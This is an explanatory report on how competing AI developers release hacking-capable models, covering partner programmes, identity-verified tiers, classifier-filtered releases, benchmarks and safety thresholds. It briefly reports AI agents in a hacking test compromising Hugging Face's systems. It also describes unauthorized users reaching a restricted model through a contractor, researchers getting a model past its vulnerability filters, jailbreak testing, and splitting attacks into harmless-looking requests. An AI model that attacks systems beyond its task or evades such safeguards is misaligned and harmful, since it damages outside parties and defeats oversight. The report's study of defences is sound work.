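# How competing AI developers release models that can hack, and what competition does to access rules

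## What cyber-capable models are and the ways they can be released

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Most are general-purpose models that ordinary customers also use to write code and draft documents. In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rated one of its models as highly capable at hacking for the first time. In April, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced a model that it judged better at hacking than all but the most skilled people.

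Anthropic gave its April model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of organisations it had picked. OpenAI put a model with comparable skills, GPT-6 Astra, on general sale in September and restricted what most customers could do with it. Other developers publish models that anyone can download.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. In early 2026, Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its partner programme. OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security, and it runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. When Mythos Preview found it, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, or one already attacked before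 a fix exists. The term refers to the maker having had zero days to prepare.

Someone who finds a flaw usually then writes a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and so proves it is real. An exploit is a program or sequence of steps that uses the vulnerability, for instance to steal data or take over the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, stress the difference because a proof of concept may show only that a bug is reachable, and an attacker may still have no way to do harm with it. In the OpenBSD case, triggering the flaw was nearly enough, since the crash was itself the harm. An exploit took much more work in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, where Mythos Preview had to chain several vulnerabilities to get from an ordinary user account to complete control.

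A well-meaning finder then tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to write a fix, or patch. Anthropic did this for both flaws and published details after the patches were out. For many other flaws that had no patch yet, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers, but Anthropic can use it later to prove what it knew in April.

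A flaw remains dangerous after a patch is published, because the patch protects only the machines whose owners install it and also shows everyone where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old code with the new and target machines that haven't been updated. A cyber-capable model can speed up finding a flaw, exploiting it and writing the patch. It does much less to speed up installation, because someone often has to test the update and restart a system that people are using.

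### Why a developer cannot simply leave the skill out

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in reasoning and in long, autonomous coding tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news account of the launch, reports that the company did not train the model on any security tasks. Looking for a vulnerability, whether to exploit it or fix it, involves the same work as looking for an ordinary bug. A programmer reads the code, works out which assumptions about input it depends on, and looks for a case where one fails. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

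A developer that wanted to remove a model's hacking skill would probably have to remove much of what its customers pay for. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or screen requests before they reach the model, but the model keeps the ability. Developers now also train models for security on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, introduced a model built to find exploitable vulnerabilities and develop fixes.

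Developers can't rely only on refusing harmful requests, because the wording often doesn't show which requests are harmful. Security work is dual use, meaning it serves both attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be about to patch the code, or may have taken it from someone else and be planning a break-in. Even a request for a working exploit can be legitimate, because companies hire testers to attack their own systems. Developers have therefore turned to asking who is making the request.

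### The range of release choices

The most restrictive option is internal use only. The developer's own staff run the model, and they can record everything it does and switch it off. The model can still harm outsiders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had not released the model responsible.

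In a partner-only release, the developer picks one by one which organisations get access. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that there would be no public release until safeguards existed for the most dangerous abilities. The developer knows every organisation on the list and can end any organisation's access. It runs the model on its own servers or a cloud company's, so it can arrange to monitor use. The drawback is that organisations left off the list can't use the model, though they may have equally old software to defend.

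Under verified access, anyone who passes set checks of identity and purpose can use the model. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026, and in August its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers for approved defenders. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations as conditions, with a physical security key also required for individual accounts from September. Approved users may get a cyber-permissive model, a version trained or configured to refuse less security work. The developer can monitor how they behave and close an account, but it has to trust that the person using the account is the one it checked.

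In a filtered general release, all customers can use the model, but risky requests are refused, blocked or passed to a weaker model. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and adds classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way on September 3, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026). The developer can see what people ask but knows far less about who they are. It can tighten the filters quickly, ban users or withdraw the model.

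Open-weight release is the least restrictive option. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer cannot then recall the model or see how people use the copies. Users can retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests. Defenders benefit because they can examine private code on their own machines without sending it to a supplier.

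*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety policy, treats hacking with hosted models as a fairly low-stakes risk. It argues that small misuse will probably come to light before large misuse, and that the developer can then withdraw the model. That depends on somebody noticing the misuse in time, and withdrawal does nothing about exploits the model has already written.

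A developer can release the same model at several points on this range. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced security functions first to a small group of testers, then to approved defenders. Everyone else would get the filtered version.

### How testers measure cyber ability

The capture-the-flag exercise is the oldest of the common tests. Its builders put a flaw in a small program or server and hide a string of text, the flag, behind it; the model passes if it retrieves the flag. Scores on one such exercise rose from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). But *ExploitGym* (2026), which introduced a harder test, points out that such exercises use artificial flaws in relatively small bodies of code.

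Tests on simulated networks come closer to a real intrusion, in which the attacker has to get in, move from machine to machine and reach something valuable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since 2023, moving from chat questions to capture-the-flag exercises to these simulations. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol completed all of them in seven of ten attempts. The result still depends on how well the builders defended the network. When AISI reported that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks, it specified that the networks were vulnerable and that its testers had directed the model to attack.

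A third approach takes flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 of them from 188 projects, some with millions of lines of code. The model gets a description of a known flaw and the unpatched code, and must write a proof of concept that triggers the flaw. By June 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 85.6% for one of its security models, according to Axios in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A high score is weaker evidence of hacking ability than it seems, because in the main task the model is told which flaw to look for and doesn't have to write a working exploit. Still, in the original trials, models accidentally found ten zero-days while trying to trigger other flaws.

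Newer tests fill those gaps. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole process of finding a flaw, writing a proof of concept and patching it, using 920 real flaws. ExploitBench (Cheng and colleagues) starts from 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It breaks exploit-writing into 16 abilities that a program can check. The highest of these is the ability to run arbitrary code inside V8.

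Tests of hacking ability quickly stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI built a new test set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and during that evaluation Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In December 2026 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest test in five hours. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", Shanklin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). A developer deciding on a release therefore relies heavily on the judgement of experts who watch the model work, and less on any one score.

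### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Several developers have set out in advance how they should respond to a worrying test result. Their published policies, called safety frameworks, specify which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share features such as conditions for halting development and plans for testing a model at its full strength. Some also contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards in response to a rival's actions.

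OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 with four risk levels. The second version kept only the top two, High and Critical, as the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* explains. The definitions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refer to "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The definitions for cybersecurity are as follows.

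| Threshold | The model can do either of these | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the finding and exploiting of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", and so remove what now limits the scale of attacks | Secure the model during development; have safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
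| Critical | Find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems with no human stepping in; or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI's definition of High capability is open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it vague and objects that a model might greatly help human hackers before it automates anything. OpenAI's leadership also decides whether the safeguards are good enough, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

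Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the upper threshold. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It delayed parts of the model's development, confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, after concluding that its new safeguards were sufficient. The Critical rating did not restrict the model to a few partners. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, but it was still applying the two thresholds in November, when it also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in a document quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

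### An earlier attempt at holding back

Developers had argued over restricted release before any model could hack. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only its smallest version. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers welcomed the caution, while others thought the danger was overblown and complained that they could not check the work. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and reported then that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

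By then, two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own copy of the full model. They released it in August, having trained it with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters to itself and let approved customers send requests to its servers, which is much closer to how developers now release cyber-capable models.

Outsiders with little to sell made the copy of GPT-2. In 2026 the comparable models belong to companies competing for the same customers, so one company's release changes what the others gain by holding back. A cautious developer may lose business to a more open rival, and its caution may protect nobody if attackers can use the rival's model instead. It may also set a standard that the rival would be embarrassed to fall below. Competition could therefore make access rules either looser or tighter.

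## Choosing who gets access: partner lists and identity checks

A developer that lets some people use a cyber-capable model with fewer refusals has to choose those people. OpenAI began in February 2026 by asking applicants to prove their identity, while Anthropic began in April with a list of organisations it had chosen. Google opened its own programme in September. In October, Anthropic expanded its verification scheme and started moving its chosen partners into it.

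### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7 with eleven launch partners: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Google was included even though its AI models compete with Anthropic's. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme.

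The partners could run Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws, examine compiled programs without the source code, and try to break into their own systems. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains many widely used free programs. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

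Anthropic hurried because other developers would soon have similar models, and some of them might not be careful. It wanted to give defenders a head start, so that they would have the ability before attackers got a comparable one. A short partner list can still protect many people because so much of the world runs the same software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, whether or not they have access to Mythos.

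On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare, and many maintained code that other organisations depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the common factor as the damage an attack could do, and estimates that for most of the new partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

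Partners can lose access because of decisions that aren't specifically about them. On June 12 the White House directed that no foreign national should use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 is the version Anthropic sold to general customers, with cyber requests blocked. Anthropic paused both models for all users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported widespread frustration.

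### The leak on launch day

A handful of people who were not on the partner list used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a private online forum, and one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location by combining the contractor's access with information about where Anthropic had kept earlier models. Hackers had obtained that information from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

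Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had viewed. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group reportedly made no attacks with the model but was still using it two weeks after the launch. If that is right, both Anthropic's partner list and its monitoring failed.

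David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He counted about 40 companies in the initial group but thought thousands of people inside them probably had access. His reasoning applies to any partner list, because the developer vets an organisation, which then decides which employees and contractors use the model. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but his only evidence was how easily this leak happened.

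### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's pilot scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began on February 5 alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI expected the model's classifiers to disrupt some legitimate security work. The scheme let researchers who verified their identity work with fewer interruptions.

OpenAI kept its more permissive models for an invitation-only programme, so verification alone wasn't enough to get them. At the highest level of access, OpenAI was picking people by hand too. It also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

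A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. The model could take apart compiled programs, which helps analysts study malware without its source code. OpenAI gave it first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Individuals who wanted only basic access could verify their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed (Willison, 2026).

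OpenAI warned that it might restrict customers with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer keeps no record of their requests. It was especially wary of customers who reached its models through another company's platform, because it could see less about who they were and what they were doing.

In May OpenAI set out three levels of access to GPT-5.5 and published examples of how responses differed between them. The first example in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) is a request for a working exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. When an ordinary customer made the request, either a classifier flagged the conversation or the model offered something safer, such as a scanner to detect vulnerable versions. The same model gave a verified defender the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable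 server to test it on.

The next request was to run the exploit against a live internet address. The model available to verified defenders declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for this and tested it on the practice server. Nothing in the request showed that the user owned the address or had permission to attack it. At this level, OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the account holder and on monitoring afterwards.

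OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5. A customer who passed the stricter checks therefore gained permission to use a skill that the ordinary model already had.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue turns off the external classifiers that screen requests, but the model is still trained to refuse the riskiest work. Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less of that work.

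OpenAI measured the difference on an internal set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. A penetration tester, someone a company pays to attack its systems, would therefore get little from Blue. Blue may still be useful for reviewing code or analysing malware, since the test consists of high-risk requests. One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. Both professional testers and thieves who want to take over people's accounts could use such a program.

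An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, register at least one physical security key, give up password and email sign-in, and then verify their identity. OpenAI reviews the request and may still refuse it. Organisations describe their security teams and the work they want to do. OpenAI now offers Red only to organisations, with some exceptions for individuals, and requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model.

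After a company is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and users of OpenAI's coding app then have to switch it on themselves. The standard safeguards still apply to the company's other requests. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass access on to customers.

Access can lapse without any misuse. Existing individual members had to register a hardware key by October 1 to keep theirs. Blue has also become less useful as OpenAI has released stronger models, because it doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until then, a Blue member whose work is blocked has to use a less capable model or obtain Red.

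### Google's Fairwind Program

On September 2, Google started its Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners, as Flynn (2026) announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Members got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security version of a fast, cheap general model. Google limits access because the model has looser cyber safeguards, according to the company's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Google also put more effort into teaching it to fix vulnerabilities than to exploit them. That should make a stolen account somewhat less valuable, though an attacker could still use the model to find flaws.

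The programme is open to government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and technology companies whose software many others build on. SiliconANGLE reported that it had more than 650 participants at launch, including Snowflake, CrowdStrike and Datadog. That is over three times as many organisations as Anthropic had announced for Glasswing by June.

Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google tells non-customers how to become customers. It then runs background checks on each applicant's history of security and ethical conduct. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, members may use the model for defence or academic research, in work such as authorised attack simulations and malware analysis. Only their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams may have access. Members must track what those employees do, require a phishing-resistant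 login, and never share or resell access.

Google soon used Fairwind to release a general model in stages as well. At the start of October, it gave a select group of Fairwind defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the programme as one of the model's safety measures, along with monitoring and action against abusive accounts.

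### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened its own verification scheme in April, soon after Glasswing. At first the scheme had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. Approval could be quick. A researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

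On October 6 Anthropic split the scheme into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the lowest tier, Defense Access, as suitable for incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply with a government ID and may also need to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

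Red Team Access covers writing exploits and attacking systems with permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. An in-house team must name its leader, show that its employer runs a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also prove its skill, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report. The organisation must carry out background checks, control the devices its testers use and limit their outgoing network connections. Anthropic aims to review applications in two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.

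Specialized Access, limited to 25 users per organisation, is for testing systems whose failure would spread widely, such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target date for completing the review. Glasswing members move into this tier and don't need new approval for current models.

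Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and knocking services offline. Members must let Anthropic keep their data unless they have an exemption, and by default human reviewers must be able to look at requests that its automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

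Under the October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn an organisation away if it cannot confirm the organisation's identity or if the organisation's main business is not cyber defence. Anthropic also considers whether the organisation might pass the ability on, whether local law could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

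The table below compares the four programmes. Its row on countries covers only the developers' programme descriptions, but their general terms of service also apply.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | Fairwind | Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Anthropic selects organisations whose software many people depend on | Identity, account security, intended use, risk, and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely | Type of organisation; background check; access controls | Identity, type of work, security controls, legal environment; proof of skill for the Red Team tier |
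| Numbers admitted | About 50 organisations in April, about 150 more in June | Expansion to thousands of people and hundreds of teams announced in April | More than 650 participants at launch | No total given; up to 75 or 25 users per organisation in the upper tiers |
| What is unlocked | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer on the newest models too, plus specialised ones | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber; early access to Gemini 4 Argon | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards loosened according to tier |
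| Data retention | No rule in the launch announcement | Zero retention not included with approval | Promise to protect customer data; no retention period given | Required, with exemptions for some organisations |
| Countries excluded | None named | None named | None named | None named, but local law can count against an applicant |

### Should the developer choose?

In April OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". There are too many legitimate defenders for a company to know them all, and choosing by hand is slow and can be arbitrary. OpenAI therefore wanted clear criteria that it could increasingly check automatically. It also expected other suppliers to release comparable models, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to use the technology before attackers did.

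In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. But it thought it could not give wide access to its own model until it had safeguards that could stop attackers without blocking defenders, and it believed no developer had these yet. Until then, it would give the model to those whose software mattered to the most people.

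In practice, the two companies' approaches are more similar than this suggests. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. OpenAI still makes central decisions because it writes the criteria. One criterion is how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which takes judgement and can't be assessed with an ID scan. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both companies as settling on selective access, which lets them help decide which defenders get the best tools.

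Partner lists serve small firms worse than identity checks do. A regional hospital or a ten-person software company was unlikely to meet a test based on harm to 100 million people. It benefits when Microsoft or Cisco patches a product it uses, but nobody on the list is checking the code it wrote itself. Under identity checks it can at least apply. The upper tiers are harder to reach because background checks and company-controlled devices cost money, and small security companies may struggle to compete without that access. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by letting a small testing firm without industry accreditation qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

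Large security companies can get access from every developer. CrowdStrike was a Glasswing launch partner and a Fairwind participant, and it belongs to OpenAI's partner programme, which lets approved firms use the models on their customers' behalf. OpenAI stresses in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that the customer never gets direct access to the model. A small business can benefit this way without passing any checks itself, but it has to buy the service from a company that has passed them.

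Neither partner lists nor identity checks fit open-source maintainers well. Their code may run on millions of machines, so a list that ranked software by importance would place them high, but many are volunteers without a company behind them. Anthropic reached some of them through foundations and donations in April, and in August it promised a further $35 million in credits for open-source security. Identity checks suit volunteers better, if they are willing to show ID and, at OpenAI, buy a security key. Anthropic offers individuals its strongest models through Defense Access, with safeguards loosened for defensive work. OpenAI offers them Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on its strongest models. Anthropic started with the more exclusive programme but is now more open than OpenAI in what it offers individuals.

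A bank outside the United States can have trouble getting and keeping access because of its nationality, which it can do little about. The only bank among Glasswing's launch partners was American, and finance wasn't one of the industries that Anthropic highlighted in June. A foreign bank can now apply for verification, but even with an excellent security record, it could be turned down because its government has the power to demand access. If it wants Specialized Access to test interbank payment systems, the US government takes part in the review. Admission wouldn't have protected it in June, when the White House ban covered foreign nationals wherever they were. OpenAI and Google are also American companies and could receive a similar order.

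The risk of stolen credentials is the best argument for limiting membership. Every new member is another account to steal, and a company can't know thousands of members as well as Anthropic could know 50 partners. But the launch-day leak came through a contractor when the list was at its shortest. The later schemes put more emphasis on securing individual logins. A hardware key defeats most phishing because it won't work on a fake website. Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use a model and that anyone can copy. Defense Access members must replace theirs every seven days and stop using them from December 15.

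Partner lists and identity checks don't stop a verified person who decides to attack someone, or an intruder who takes over a computer that is already logged in. The developer has to notice the misuse from the requests themselves, which is why data retention matters. Exemptions from retention help customers with confidential code, but they leave the developer with less to examine when something goes wrong.

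In August Anthropic found a way to serve more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product for business customers. A customer selects code, Mythos 5 examines it in the background, and the customer receives a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit, so a stolen login is less useful to an attacker than one that gives direct access to the model. An attacker could still use the list of unpatched flaws, particularly if they managed to submit someone else's code.

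## Releasing to everyone with cyber requests blocked

Most customers never apply for special access, and developers want to sell their best models to them too. On June 9, 2026, two months after giving Mythos Preview to a short list of partners, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public. It sold the same model as two products, so it charged the same price for both. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that block most risky cybersecurity work, while the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted.

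With this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a weaker model for the public. A customer who passes the checks for Mythos gets the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has kept the arrangement since, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model.

### How Fable 5 handles a request

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 to find the flaws in a program and write an exploit for each one. Classifiers check both the request and Fable's output. If they flag either one, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the customer sees a notice about the switch. Anthropic prefers this to a plain refusal because the customer still gets an answer from a good model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the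 high-risk requests.

At first, Anthropic didn't give this notice for every safeguard. It also limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models without telling affected users. Willison recounts that after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made those limits visible too.

Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including requests that arrive through other companies' platforms. An attacker can split an operation into requests that each look harmless, and investigators can connect them only if they have the records. Anthropic doesn't train models on this data, and it logs every time a person looks at it. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrides customers' existing zero-retention agreements.

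In July Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware or ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
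| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The second and third categories depend partly on what other companies sell. If a rival releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, finding that kind of flaw becomes low-risk by Anthropic's definition, even though Fable's own ability hasn't changed.

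Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable as much larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin catches more of the harmful requests that look almost harmless. It also limits what someone gains by fooling the classifier slightly, since they may only get help with harmless work.

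The filters became stricter when Fable returned on July 1, after a government order had taken it off the market. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify vulnerabilities it was not supposed to identify. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### What Anthropic's test results show

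At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all customers, most of whom don't work in security. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average could still be below 5%. Security analysts can therefore learn little from the figure about how often their own sessions would be interrupted, although it is a fair guide for customers in other fields.

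Anthropic also tested Fable on hacking tasks with the classifiers set to block requests outright, and the model made no progress. Nobody was trying to get around the safeguards in those tests. A prompting method that gets around them is called a jailbreak, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, but they found none in over 1,000 hours of work.

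A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person, which is modest compared with what a criminal group or government could put in. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing but had not completed one. Another outside tester found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That is good evidence that Fable resists casual misuse, but a determined attacker can spread an attempt over many messages and invent new techniques.

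Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak of the filters. It aims to make these jailbreaks so slow and expensive to find that it can detect one before anyone uses it widely. The 30 days of records are part of that plan.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision after warning on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, during both training and use. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but that OpenAI applied lessons from it to the new controls. OpenAI held back some of the larger training runs for future versions until August 28.

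The strongest evidence for the Critical rating, which OpenAI confirmed on September 1, came from tests in which its experts had Astra attack widely used, well-defended software. The experts could supervise for safety but couldn't offer ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that after 29 hours the model had found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to run code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual defences, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

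Results were more mixed from Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models for hacking ability. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the rating depends heavily on the company's own expert tests.

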